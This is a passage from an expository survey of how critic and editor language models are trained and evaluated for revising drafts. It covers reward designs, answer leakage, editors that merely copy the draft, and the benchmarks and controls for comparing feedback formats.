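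On dialogue, the task closest to value alignment, the rival critic beat RCO by 42.5% to 25% on comments and by 42.5% to 35% on revisions. The difference in revisions is only three of 40 drafts, so it may be chance. But RCO's overall lead depends heavily on its results in maths and code, which give little reason to expect the same advantage in advice to a worried relative.

### When the draft is already right

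A critic also has to recognise when nothing needs changing. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, found that rewarding only the revision teaches this badly. They tried three rewards on maths problems:

- 1 for a correct revision and 0 for a wrong one
- the revision's score minus the draft's score
- 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one right, and 0 for a wrong revision

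The first two rewards each made the critic too cautious, so it left many errors in place. Their similar effect is expected because they differ only by a constant for any given draft, and so rank all comments the same way. The third reward made the critic too aggressive, so the editor corrected more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones.

For example, suppose 70% of drafts are right and the critic can't tell which. If it always approves the draft, accuracy stays at 70%. If it always demands a change, the editor might correct 60% of the wrong answers and spoil 30% of the right ones, which lowers accuracy to 67%. The first reward therefore favours approving everything. The third reward averages 0.14 for approval and 0.28 for demanding a change, so it favours always demanding a change, even though this makes the answers worse.

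Critique-RL deals with this in two stages after imitation. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the draft is correct and 0 if not, and the revision doesn't count. In the second, the reward is

R = r_revision + β₁ × r_verdict − β₂ × KL

where r_revision is 1 for a correct revision, r_verdict is the reward from the first stage, and KL measures how far the critic has moved from where that stage left it.

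The critic started from 6,000 comments by a small Qwen model, kept only if they had led to correct revisions. The editor came from the same base model as the critic. Xi and colleagues first trained it to follow comments and then kept it fixed. These are the results for 7-billion-parameter models:

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Correct verdicts on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% | – |
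| Imitation only | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| Reward for the revision only (CTRL) | 53.9% | 81.4% | 65.0% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 85.2% |

On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems, the editor did worse with the imitation-trained critic than with no critic. Critique-RL did best on every set, though its lead over CTRL on AQuA was under one point.

In ablations with 3-billion-parameter models, dropping the verdict stage lowered accuracy on MATH from 48.6% to 47.6%, and dropping the revision stage lowered it to 45.9%. Better verdicts accounted for only part of the gain. When an outside source identified the wrong drafts for the 7B models, the editor reached 63.1% with Critique-RL's comments and 55.7% with those of the imitation-trained critic.

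Most drafts have no right answer to check a verdict against, so for news summaries Xi and colleagues used a reward model, a model trained to score text. The critic had to predict the draft's score and then help to raise it. The average score was 19.69 without a critic, 19.94 with an untrained critic and 20.81 with a trained one. The same reward model supplied the training signal and the test scores, so the result shows that the critic learned to help raise that model's scores. Whether readers would notice the difference is unknown.

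### Keeping comments from successful attempts

The outcome can also determine which comments a critic imitates. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Lighthouse of Language*, did this for agents, models that act step by step in an environment. Their method, Critique-Guided Improvement (CGI), covers online shopping, simple science experiments and crafting items from Minecraft. In CGI, the draft is a proposed action, such as going to the bathroom to measure a substance's temperature, and a comment might point out that the agent hasn't picked up the thermometer.

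GPT-4 wrote the training comments while looking at an expert's solution to the same task. In each comment, it assessed whether the action helped, whether it was possible and whether it wasted effort, then gave a grade and suggested a revision. Yang and colleagues kept only the comments from successful attempts and trained Llama 3 8B to imitate them. This filter is coarse because it keeps bad comments when the agent succeeds anyway and removes good ones when the agent fails for another reason.

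The agent proposed five actions at each step, read a comment on each and then chose what to do. The table shows average scores across the three environments for two versions of an 8B Llama editor.

| Feedback | Untrained editor | Editor trained on expert solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.65 | 51.66 |
| Numerical scores | 23.64 | 56.08 |
| The editor's own comments | 10.19 | 34.13 |
| Comments from GPT-4o | 32.28 | 54.04 |
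| Comments from the trained critic | 61.44 | 62.21 |

For the untrained editor, the small specialist critic was nearly twice as good as GPT-4o. The specialist had been trained on comments informed by expert solutions to these kinds of tasks and GPT-4o had not, so the comparison is better evidence about specialised training than about writing comments in general. Yang and colleagues also took 350 training scenarios from ScienceWorld's test set, and any that were also among the 200 used for evaluation would have inflated the ScienceWorld score.

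The critic helped much less when the editor had already trained on expert solutions. Yang and colleagues then gave the untrained editor three rounds of training on successful attempts, including examples of comments and the actions that followed them. Its average score rose to 74.20, compared with 58.21 for an editor trained for three rounds on its own successes without a critic.

### Vague advice

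Akyürek and colleagues found that their critic's comments on summaries were often repetitive or generic, such as a complaint that the answer "is wrong and should be fixed", even though they rewarded the critic when its comments led to good revisions. GPT-3 could revise a summary about as well when told "Improve the answer." as when given a comment from the imitation-trained critic, so a vague comment could still receive a decent reward.

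*ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic for detecting sarcasm in posts with images. It sends each comment to a frozen editor and treats any comment that brings no visible improvement as neutral. Training compares several comments on the same draft, so a neutral comment is at a disadvantage whenever another one helps. *CriticGen* (2026) ties the score, reason, suggestion and rewrite to the same criteria for each task, so a low score must lead to a suggestion about the same fault.

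RCO provides some evidence that rewarding a critic for the revisions its comments lead to makes the comments more specific. When raters preferred a comment from RCO's critic to one from a rival critic, their most common reason was that it gave constructive suggestions or detailed steps (41%), whereas the most common reason for preferring the rival's comment was a more thorough analysis (44%). Yu and colleagues found that the rival's comments tended to analyse errors at length and then offer vague suggestions.

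A fair test must also account for the improvement an editor would make with any second attempt. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) compares revisions guided by a critic with new attempts made without one, in online shopping and science tasks. The guided revisions improved more throughout training, and their advantage was largest in the late stages. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a stricter control, which replaces every comment with the same notice that the solution contains errors and needs redoing. If real comments do no better than this notice, their content doesn't help the editor.

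### Invented faults

A critic may criticize something that isn't wrong. In one of Akyürek and colleagues' examples, the imitation-trained critic criticized a summary for omitting the killing of a friend, although the story contains no killing. GPT-3 did not act on the comment. In another example, the critic's comment called for adding a friend and dinner to a summary of a man's feelings about his life, and GPT-3 added them. An editor that follows comments faithfully is therefore more likely to act on false ones.

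Critique-RL's reward for correct verdicts is the best-supported remedy. With the 7B models, it raised the share of correct verdicts from 67.6% under imitation alone to 85.2% on MATH, and from 68.7% to 78.1% on AQuA. But a critic can correctly reject an answer and still blame the wrong step. Xi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct solutions and had it rate 600 comments that had helped turn a wrong answer into a right one. It rated 93.3% of them as high quality, so about one in 15 fell short even though the revision succeeded. The sample excluded comments that failed to help.

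*Be My Tutor* (2026) describes a check that takes less compute and is meant to catch comments unrelated to the problem. The critic must first name one technical concept from the question, and a program discards the comment if that concept doesn't appear in the question's text. A comment that named "dizziness" from the question and then made a false claim about it would still pass.

### Comments that give away the answer

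When a problem has one correct answer, the easiest way for a critic to earn a reward is to state that answer. If the critic writes "the answer is 42" and the editor copies it, both receive the full reward, even if neither found the error in the draft.

Critics can supply the right words in their comments, which is useful if the aim is only a better revision, and edit scripts do it all the time. It becomes a problem when the critic has seen a reference answer in training that it won't have in use, or when researchers want to know whether an editor can learn from an explanation.

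Researchers have tried several safeguards:

- *Feedback Friction* (2025) tells the critic to explain the faulty steps without revealing the final answer.
- *In-Place Feedback* (2025) scans each finished comment and masks any words that reveal the answer.
- *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* has a variant that deletes any criticism containing the reference answer, unless the draft already contains it.

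A filter that searches for the exact answer can miss a paraphrase, such as "one more than 41". To measure how often comments leak, *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) used a separate judge model to compare the solution, the draft and the comment. At most 5% of comments revealed information that made the problem trivial, and the rate was lowest when the critic had seen neither the answer nor the solution. Withholding the answer is therefore more reliable than filtering, but it also makes real errors harder for the critic to find. The audit used only one editor, and its figures depend on what the judge model counted as a leak.

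A critic commenting on advice about tablets could write a complete new reply for the editor to copy. This is the closest it can come to giving away the answer, because there is no single answer to reveal. A judge would reward the critic if the reply was good, but the critic would then be doing the editor's job.

### Comments that suit one editor

In the CGI results, the same critic helped one editor but not another. In the shopping environment, its comments raised the untrained editor's score from 13.49 to 56.80 but lowered the score of the editor trained on expert solutions from 76.12 to 74.68.

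Training with several editors may make a critic more adaptable. RCO trained its critic with four, and the critic's comments also helped the 70B Llama model, which wasn't used in training. With the rival critic's comments, that model did worse than with no comments. Critique-RL trained with only one editor, and its advantage shrank when the editor was much stronger. A 72B Qwen model scored 79.1% on 500 problems from MATH without a critic, 79.2% with the imitation-trained 7B critic and 80.3% with Critique-RL's critic.

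A critic could also drift into wording that steers its editor but means little to a person. Akyürek and colleagues looked for this and found few signs of it. Nearly all the comments on plans and word lists were grammatical, which they suspect is because GPT-3 responds better to natural language than to gibberish. But RL4F has no explicit safeguard against such drift, which they warn could raise scores while making the comments harder to interpret.

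Kim and colleagues accept that comments should suit a particular editor, and they try to reward the critic only for improvements its comments caused. A reward based on the revision alone would not do this, because an editor may improve a draft while ignoring the comment. Their judge therefore reads the request, draft, comment and revision together. It scores whether the comment identifies a real weakness, whether the editor followed it, whether that aspect of the draft improved, and whether everything stayed faithful to the request. It then gives an overall mark from 1 to 10, which becomes the critic's reward.

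Suppose the comment on the reply about the tablets asks for the missing advice about a pharmacist, but the editor only removes the insult. That edit improves the reply, so a reward based on the revision would go up. Under Kim and colleagues' scheme, the comment should get a low mark because the editor didn't act on it. That may be unfair to a correct comment, but it pushes the critic towards wording that this editor will follow.

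As the editor improves, the critic's old advice may become unnecessary, or the editor may be able to handle harder advice. Kim and colleagues therefore train the two in turn, first adapting the critic to the current editor and then training the editor to prefer its successful revisions to its original drafts. On creative writing and research reports, an 8B critic trained with their reward did better than an untrained 120B critic, and better than critics rewarded only for the revision or only for the comment. Training both models in turn brought a further gain, and the 8B editor's score on a writing benchmark rose from 72.33 to 76.72. Automatic judges supplied both the reward and the benchmark scores, so the improvement may partly reflect preferences those judges share.

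## Training an editor to follow each kind of message

A program can apply a complete edit script, so it needs no trained editor. Every other kind of message leaves some of the writing to a model, which may need training to use the message. A training example usually contains a task x, a draft y, a message m and a revision y′, and the editor learns to produce y′ from the other three.

### What a training example needs

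Drafts and revisions are often available without messages. The cost of adding the message depends on its form.

| Message | Usual source |
|---|---|
| Edit script | A program that compares the two texts |
| Error spans | Annotators or a critic model |
| Prose comment | People or a stronger model |
| Verdict | A test, a rating, or the fact that someone revised the draft |

Second Thoughts got its edits by the first route, and the editor in Detect, Critique, Refine learned from comments that GPT-4 wrote.

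A program could also produce rough error spans by marking every word of the draft that the reviser changed. But the spans would not show the type of fault, and they would include words changed only to make a new sentence fit. They would also miss places where the reviser only added text. A model could compare the two texts afterwards and write a comment, but the comment would be a guess at the reviser's reasons.

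The message also has to match the revision. If a comment mentions three faults and the reviser fixed only two, the editor learns that it may skip some complaints. If the reviser also rewrote a paragraph the comment didn't mention, the editor learns to over-edit. Such mismatches are common with comments, since one person may write the comment and another the revision. They can't occur with a computed script, which lists exactly what changed.

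### Why an editor learns to copy

Training normally minimises this loss:

L = −Σ log p(y′ₜ | x, y, m, earlier tokens of y′)

The sum runs over every token of the revision. In a light revision, nearly all those tokens also appear in the draft.

Suppose a revision replaces ten scattered tokens in a 200-token draft and copies the other 190. This table shows invented probabilities and the losses calculated from them.

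| Editor | Probability of each copied token | Probability of each new token | Loss on 190 copies | Loss on 10 new tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not learned to copy | 0.30 | 0.01 | 228.8 | 46.1 | 274.8 |
| Copies but ignores the message | 0.95 | 0.01 | 9.7 | 46.1 | 55.8 |
| Copies and follows the message | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 8.8 |

Learning to copy reduces the loss by 219 points, and learning to follow the message reduces it by another 47. Copying therefore accounts for 82% of the possible improvement. It is also much easier, because the editor only has to find its place in the draft and repeat the next word. To follow a comment, the editor has to interpret the complaint, find the relevant passage and produce better wording.

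The third editor still has the lowest loss, so with enough data and training the model should learn to behave like it. An editor that stops at the second stage behaves worse than you would expect from its loss. If it can't tell which tokens will change, its best policy is to give copying a probability of 0.95 at every position, because 95% of the tokens are copies. Many systems generate text greedily, choosing the most probable token each time. That token is always the copy, so the editor returns the draft unchanged, even though its probabilities imply ten changes on average.

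One possible remedy is to multiply the loss on changed tokens by a weight w. In the example, changed tokens make up 5% of the total weight when w is 1 and half of it when w is 19. But an editor that still ignores the message would respond by raising its probability of a change at every position, from q to

wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With q at 0.05, a weight of 5 raises this to 0.21 and a weight of 19 raises it to 0.5. Weighting can therefore turn an editor that changes nothing into one that makes changes at random. It helps only if the editor also learns from the message where changes belong.

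A program that gives extra weight only to new words would miss deletions. If the reviser removes the sentence about dizziness from the reply about the blood pressure tablets, the revision contains no new words. For a deletion, the program should give the extra weight to the first token after the gap, where the editor has to skip ahead instead of continuing to copy.

### HelpSteer3: collecting feedback and edits

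The clearest example of this copying comes from HelpSteer3, for which Wang and colleagues collected human feedback and edits. More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries read answers by a range of language models to real users' requests. The requests covered general questions, science, coding and 13 languages besides English.

Each annotator wrote two to ten sentences about an answer, starting with a fixed phrase that rated it from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Three to five people commented on each answer, and Wang and colleagues kept the three comments whose ratings agreed most. They found that a rating that differed from the others was usually mistaken.

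A separate group then used this feedback to edit the answers. They received only answers in the middle of the range, since a perfect answer needs no edit and a useless one needs a complete rewrite. In total, 81,642 answers received feedback and 14,461 were edited.

To match the comments to the revisions, Wang and colleagues had every editor summarize the changes. They used a Llama model to check whether the summary covered each comment and dropped those it didn't, which left an average of 2.3 comments per edit. They put these in every possible order so that the model being trained wouldn't learn to treat the first comment as the most important.

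This filter removes ignored comments but doesn't detect changes that no comment requested. Early in the project, many editors followed their own opinions instead of the feedback. Wang and colleagues reviewed a sample of these disagreements and usually sided with the person who wrote the feedback. They suspect editors had an incentive to overlook serious faults, which took more work to fix. The team had such edits redone and kept the bad versions for later use.

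### Training the two models

Both models started from Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The critic learned to imitate the human comments, and the editor learned to imitate the human edits. After this stage, the editor returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the feedback described clear faults. Wang and colleagues suspect that the editor learned the copying shortcut because human edits keep most of the original tokens, but they did not test this. They also generated the revisions greedily, which would make the problem worse, as explained above.

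Their remedy was to compare whole revisions. They built 3,274 sets of examples in which a good edit competes either with one of the bad human edits or with an exact copy of the draft. A reward model r learned to score the good edit higher by minimising

−log σ(r(good) − r(bad))

where σ turns the difference into a probability. An exact copy of the draft counts as one failure here, however many of its tokens are right.

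Reinforcement learning then trained the editor to earn higher scores. The method compares each revision with the average of the others that the editor wrote for the same draft:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − average of the other rewards

In an invented example, three of four revisions copy the draft and score −1, while the fourth makes a good edit and scores 1. The good edit gets +2 and each copy gets −0.67, so training makes the good edit more likely and the copies less likely. After this stage, Wang and colleagues no longer saw plain copies.

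### How much the feedback contributed

Wang and colleagues tested the pair on answers by another 70-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron. AlpacaEval is a set of mostly easy requests, and Arena Hard is a set of difficult ones. Both are scored automatically.

| Set-up | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, unrevised | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Untrained critic and untrained editor | 64.6 | 84.6 |
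| Trained critic, untrained editor | 66.2 | 85.4 |
| Editor trained and used without feedback | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Trained critic and editor, imitation only | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Trained critic and editor, after reinforcement learning | 62.8 | 87.0 |

The fairest test of the feedback is to compare the fourth and fifth rows, because those editors had the same training apart from the comments. Feedback raised the score on hard requests by 1.9 points and lowered it on easy ones by 3. Each Arena Hard score has a margin of error of about ±1.5 points, so the gain is weak evidence at best. On easy requests, an editor trained to improve answers without comments seems to do at least as well as one trained to act on them.

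The weaker Llama 3.3 gained far more from the trained pair. Its Arena Hard score rose from 62.4 to 74.8, though Wang and colleagues did not report a result for the version without feedback for that model.

### Scaling drafts, feedback and edits

A system with a separate critic and editor can use extra computing to write more drafts, collect more comments on each draft, or make several revisions from the same comments. Wang and colleagues increased each of these numbers from 2 to 16 on Arena Hard.

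| What increased from 2 to 16 | Score with 2 | Score with 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts, with no editing | 86.4 | 88.5 |
| Drafts, each edited once | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Useful comments per draft | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Revisions from one set of comments | 88.4 | 89.6 |

In every row except the third, a reward model picked the best of the finished texts, so some of those gains come from selection rather than from the editor. With 16 drafts, editing added 1.7 points over selection alone.

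For the third row, Wang and colleagues had to find comments an editor could use, because many of the critic's comments only described the draft. They generated four times as many comments as they needed and ranked them by how often they contained "however", "improve", "lack", "benefit" or "but". This filter is crude, but the score still rose by 2 points without any choice between finished texts.

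With eight drafts and 16 useful comments on each, the system reached 91.0. A newer reward model raised this to 92.7, slightly above the scores of OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 at the time (March 2025). That change added almost as much as any other in the table. On 44 ordinary requests, people preferred the full system's answer 16 times and the unrevised answer 7 times, with 21 ties. This result agrees with the automatic scores, but a split of 16 to 7 could be due to chance.

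Wang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.3 on the system's finished revisions so that it could do without the system. Its first drafts then scored 88.8 on Arena Hard, up from 62.4. But this model writes without receiving comments, so nobody can see how a comment changes its output.

### Following a checklist

*RefineBench* measures more directly whether an editor did what the message asked, which higher average scores don't show. Each of its 1,000 problems comes with about ten yes-or-no requirements, and GPT-4.1 checks the answer against them after every turn. The table gives the percentage of answers that met every requirement at the start and after five turns under three conditions.

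| Model | First answer | No guidance | Whole checklist | Failed items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | – | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | – | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | – | 98.4 |

The larger models could make most of the repairs, but only when given the requirements. Giving Gemini the requirements added 44.5 points, and identifying which ones its latest answer failed added another 18.9. The smallest Llama model failed most of the time even when given the list of failed requirements, so an editor can be unable to follow even a precise message.

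The grader uses the same checklist that supplies the message, so this tests whether the editor follows explicit demands. An answer could satisfy every item and still get worse in some way the list doesn't cover.

In another test, the message included only half the checklist. The models fixed the items they received and struggled with the others. This is a drawback for someone who wants the best possible answer and would like the editor to look for similar problems elsewhere, but an author who asked for one change may be glad that the rest stayed the same.

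### When good feedback fails

The results in *Feedback Friction* are less encouraging. The models had up to ten attempts at each question in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, with access to the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution.

Better feedback helped a great deal. On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with explanations, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by making full use of the feedback, and on AIME even the best models stayed 15–25% short of it.

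Another model, o4-mini, classified the causes of failure on questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 never got right. It attributed at most 31% of the failures on any task to poor feedback. It attributed between 63% and 100%, depending on the task, to "feedback resistance", meaning that the model failed to use clear and correct feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of these classifications.

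The "resistance" category includes models that tried to follow the advice and couldn't, although the name suggests refusal. This probably matters for base-16 multiplication, where no model passed 20%. On multiple-choice questions, models often went back to the same one or two options after being told those were wrong, which looks more like ignoring the message.

The study tested two remedies. Making the model's choices more random at each attempt barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding those it had already tried helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target. The study also looked for causes and found no clear link with the model's confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone can't explain why models get stuck.

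These findings are consistent with *RefineBench* if feedback is harder to follow when it leaves more of the work to the editor. A checklist item often states the content that the answer needs, whereas the maths feedback deliberately withheld the answer, so the model had to work it out again. A comment such as "this sounds cold" also leaves most of the work to the editor, but many different revisions would be acceptable. Neither experiment tested such comments separately.

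*Feedback Friction* can't measure over-editing. A model retried only the answers it had got wrong, so its accuracy could never fall.

### Does a strong editor still need the message?

As editors improve, they find more faults by themselves. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much feedback still adds. They took good answers to 500 hard requests, mainly in coding and maths, and had a model plant one fault in each. The model swapped cause and effect, left out a crucial detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a logical condition. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command, so the command deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones.

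Two editors then revised the damaged answers with feedback of different strengths. A third model judged whether each revision had fixed the planted fault.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

(For Qwen, the text of the paper gives lower figures for the first and last rows, 42.7% and 77.9%, with a similar gap between them.)

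Each extra piece of information helped both editors, and the weaker one gained far more. The stronger editor, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed most of the faults without any message, but it may have had an advantage because it had also inserted them.

The researchers ran a second test with comments that real users made in conversations. Feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are much less certain because the judge's decisions agreed poorly with a human's on the real comments (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), compared with good agreement on the planted faults (0.81).

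A different kind of evaluation gave the opposite impression. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a judge which of two Gemini revisions was better, it preferred the one made without feedback 37.8% of the time and the one made with feedback 27.2%, with ties making up the rest. This doesn't mean that Gemini did better without feedback, because if both revisions had fixed the fault, the judge might reasonably have preferred the one with other improvements. But the judge also did poorly when only the revision with feedback had fixed the fault, choosing it just 54.6% of the time.

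The same judge had almost no trouble telling a damaged answer from the original when the fault was the only difference, but revisions differ in many other ways. Without feedback, the editors made more changes to tone and layout, and the judge seems to have scored these changes too highly.

This is a problem for anyone who uses such a judge to train an editor, or to train a critic with outcome rewards. An editor that makes the one correction the user asked for could lose to an editor that leaves the fault in place and tidies the headings. Over many examples, training would then favour editors that ignore the message. A separate reward for carrying out the request would reduce this risk, if the judge can check whether the editor did so.

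### Wrong, partial and empty messages

An editor trained only on accurate comments learns that every comment deserves a change. In use it will also meet comments that are wrong or incomplete, and drafts that need no comment at all. Its training data could include all of these, as with the reply about the tablets:

| Message | A suitable target |
|---|---|
| Correct: "Nothing supports the claim that the dizziness always passes." | The reply without that claim |
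| Partial: "Don't call the father an idiot." | The reply without the insult, and perhaps with the other faults fixed |
| Wrong: "Add that dizziness shows the tablets are working." | The reply without this addition |
| Empty | The reply unchanged |

When a message mentions only some of the problems, the target revision determines how the editor learns to handle the rest. If the revision fixes only the insult, the editor learns to fix only what the message mentions. If it also fixes the dangerous advice, the editor learns to treat a comment as an example of what is wrong, not a full list. Training on both kinds of revision without a signal to distinguish them would make the editor's behaviour hard to predict.

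Empty messages are easy for the editor to learn from because they are easy to recognize. Training on them isn't strictly necessary, since a program can return the draft without calling the editor, as Detect, Critique, Refine does when its detector finds no error. If training includes them, they add targets that consist entirely of copied tokens. If half the examples had empty messages, the share of changed tokens in the earlier example would fall from 5% to 2.5%.

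Wrong messages are harder to handle. The editor can tell a false comment from a true one only by checking it against the source document or its own knowledge. Suppose it can't check, and 20% of the comments in training are false but look like the others. The editor's best estimate is then that it should follow any given comment with 80% probability. If it always takes the likelier option, it will follow every false comment, and if it instead follows comments at random 80% of the time, it will reject a fifth of the true ones.

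There is little direct evidence on this kind of training. HelpSteer3 has a placeholder for cases where no feedback is left, but Wang and colleagues give no separate results for it. Their data also favour edits that follow the feedback. They dropped comments that the human editors had ignored, some of which may have been wrong, and the reward model was trained to give lower scores to edits by people who disagreed with the feedback. That was sensible given how often the feedback was right, but it is unclear how their editor would respond to a confident comment that is false.

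*RefineBench* uses partial checklists only to test existing models. The results suggest that many models already address only the listed faults, so a designer who wants an editor to look for other faults would probably have to train it to do so.

### From prose to rewards: Text2Grad

Sometimes a critic's message has the wrong form for the system that needs it, and a program or another model has to convert it. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns prose comments into a training signal for individual words. It uses this signal to train the model that writes the draft rather than a separate editor, though the same conversion could in principle train an editor on its revisions.

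The conversion has three steps.

1. GPT-4o reasons about a response, writes a comment, and lists "good spans" and "poor spans" that the comment supports.
2. A smaller Llama model learns to write both the comment and the two lists. It then takes over from GPT-4o.
3. Each token in a good span gets a reward of +1, each token in a poor span gets −1, and every other token gets 0.

Training then follows this sum, where δₜ is the reward for token t:

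Σ δₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y)

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the model's parameters that would make the token more likely. A reward of +1 moves the parameters in that direction, −1 moves them in the opposite direction, and 0 has no direct effect. In practice, the algorithm also passes some of each reward back to earlier tokens and limits how much the model can change.

The conversion assigns a location to every complaint, even one that has none. In the paper's example, GPT-4o comments that a summary leaves out a character's worry that a manuscript may be rejected. The conversion marks two spans in the summary as poor, "first time author" and "finding a good editor". Training will make those words less likely, but the rewards don't indicate that the worry is missing.

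The reasons and the severity of each error are also lost, since a false claim and a clumsy phrase both become −1. The reasons still help GPT-4o choose the spans, however. When the researchers had the model label spans without reasoning first, the average score on four programming tests was 59.2%, compared with 66.1% with reasoning and 62.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward per answer. On summaries, the version without reasoning still beat the single reward (a ROUGE-L of 0.275 against 0.262) but scored below the full method's 0.291.

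Labeling more tokens did not improve the score. The full method labeled about 30% of the tokens in the summaries. A version that labeled about 70% scored only 0.196, apparently because many of its labels fell on words like "the" and "of".

The small model's labels are also rather noisy. In code, GPT-4o had also marked 84% of the tokens the small model marked as poor, and the small model found 71% of the tokens GPT-4o marked. In answers to open questions, these figures were 46% and 22%. Problems with tone or helpfulness are evidently harder to pin to particular words than bugs are, and a reply about blood pressure tablets is more like the answers to open questions than like code.

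### From edits to a written preference: PRELUDE

The opposite conversion turns exact edits into prose. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes PRELUDE, a framework for writing assistants whose users correct the drafts before using them. A language model compares the draft with the user's version and describes the preference that might explain the changes. The assistant stores this description and adds it to the prompt when a similar task comes up. The model's parameters stay the same. The researchers tested the idea on summaries and emails, with GPT-4 simulating users who had hidden preferences, and measured success by how little those users still had to edit.

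Suppose a user changes "He should consult his pharmacist regarding the dizziness" to "Ask the pharmacist about the dizziness together." A model might infer the preference "use short, plain sentences", "suggest things the two can do together" or "avoid telling the father what he should do". All three fit the edit, but each would lead to a different reply next time. An edit script records the change but not the reason for it. A written preference adds a reason, which remains a guess until further edits support it or the user confirms it.

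The preference also loses the details of the edit. Nobody could reconstruct the user's sentence from "use short, plain sentences", or tell which sentence had been too long. But the preference can guide a reply about a different illness, even one that shares no words with the first reply, which the edit script cannot do. And because the preference is in plain language, the user can read it and correct it if the assistant has drawn the wrong lesson.

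Such a preference may be right for only one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had to remove many user comments for that reason, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. They judged that just under half of the comments contained something that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. If an assistant learned from the rest without noting whose preferences they were, it would give vegan recipes to people who had asked only for a pasta recipe.

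## Experiments that change the form of the feedback

Suppose one team builds a critic that writes edit scripts, another builds a critic that writes prose, and the second system produces better revisions. The prose may be the reason, but the second critic may also have found more faults, described them at greater length or worked with a better editor. The result would help someone choose between those two systems, but it would be weak evidence about which form of feedback to use in another system.

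The choice of editor alone can greatly affect the results. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models feedback from a program that correctly reported every remaining fault. The models had up to eight revisions to meet checkable requirements, such as an exact number of words or a certain word in a certain position. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the small Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

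Because each model had started from its own draft, Jiang and colleagues also had pairs of models revise the same drafts to an exact length. On drafts by GLM-4 9B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 85.4% of the time and GLM only 8.3%. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when the feedback was to add up to 20 words or cut up to 10.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Let j be the critic's judgement of a draft and F a way of writing it down, so that the message is m = F(j). The effect of switching from one form, F₁, to another, F₂, is

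average of [ Q(x, E(x, y, F₂(j))) − Q(x, E(x, y, F₁(j))) ]

Here Q is again a measure of the revision's quality. The task x, draft y, judgement j and editor E are the same in both terms. In practice this means controlling quite a few things:

| Hold fixed | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Task and draft | One form may get the easier drafts. |
| Faults, severity and remedy | A better diagnosis may look like a better format. |
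| Replacement words | One message may supply wording that the other leaves to the editor. |
| Length | The editor may lose track of a long message in any format. |
| Editor and its training | An editor trained on comments may handle edit scripts badly. |
| Number of attempts and visible history | Extra attempts can raise the score by themselves. |
| Measure of quality | Overlap with one reference text favours the message that describes that text. |

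The replacement words are easy to overlook. Here are four messages about the insult in the reply on blood pressure tablets:

| | Without replacement words | With replacement words |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled fields | Span: "is being an idiot". Fault: disrespectful. | Span: "is being an idiot". Fault: disrespectful. Replace with: "has a fair complaint". |
| Prose | It is disrespectful to say that the father "is being an idiot". | It is disrespectful to say that the father "is being an idiot", so say that he "has a fair complaint". |

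Messages in the same column differ only in form, and messages in the same row differ only in content. A study that compares the top right message with the bottom left one changes both.

Some of the requirements conflict. Labelled fields usually need fewer words than prose, so making the two messages the same length means padding one or trimming the other. A plain edit script has no place for reasons, so a comment with exactly the same content has to leave them out. A designer might also want to know how each form performs at its best, which needs a separate experiment.

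A good test also needs a condition with no message. If a model rewrites the messages to change their form, the test needs another condition where the model paraphrases them in their original form, because paraphrasing alone may have an effect.

*FeedbackEval* (2025), a code repair benchmark, shows how hard it is to meet all these conditions. According to a replication, *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), it covers 394 Python tasks and includes feedback from tests, a code checker and a language model. Mixed feedback worked best, and one kind of model-written comment did worse than simply asking for a repair. These results rank sources of information rather than formats. A failed test can reveal a wrong output, while a code checker may only flag an unused variable.

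### One judgement written seven ways

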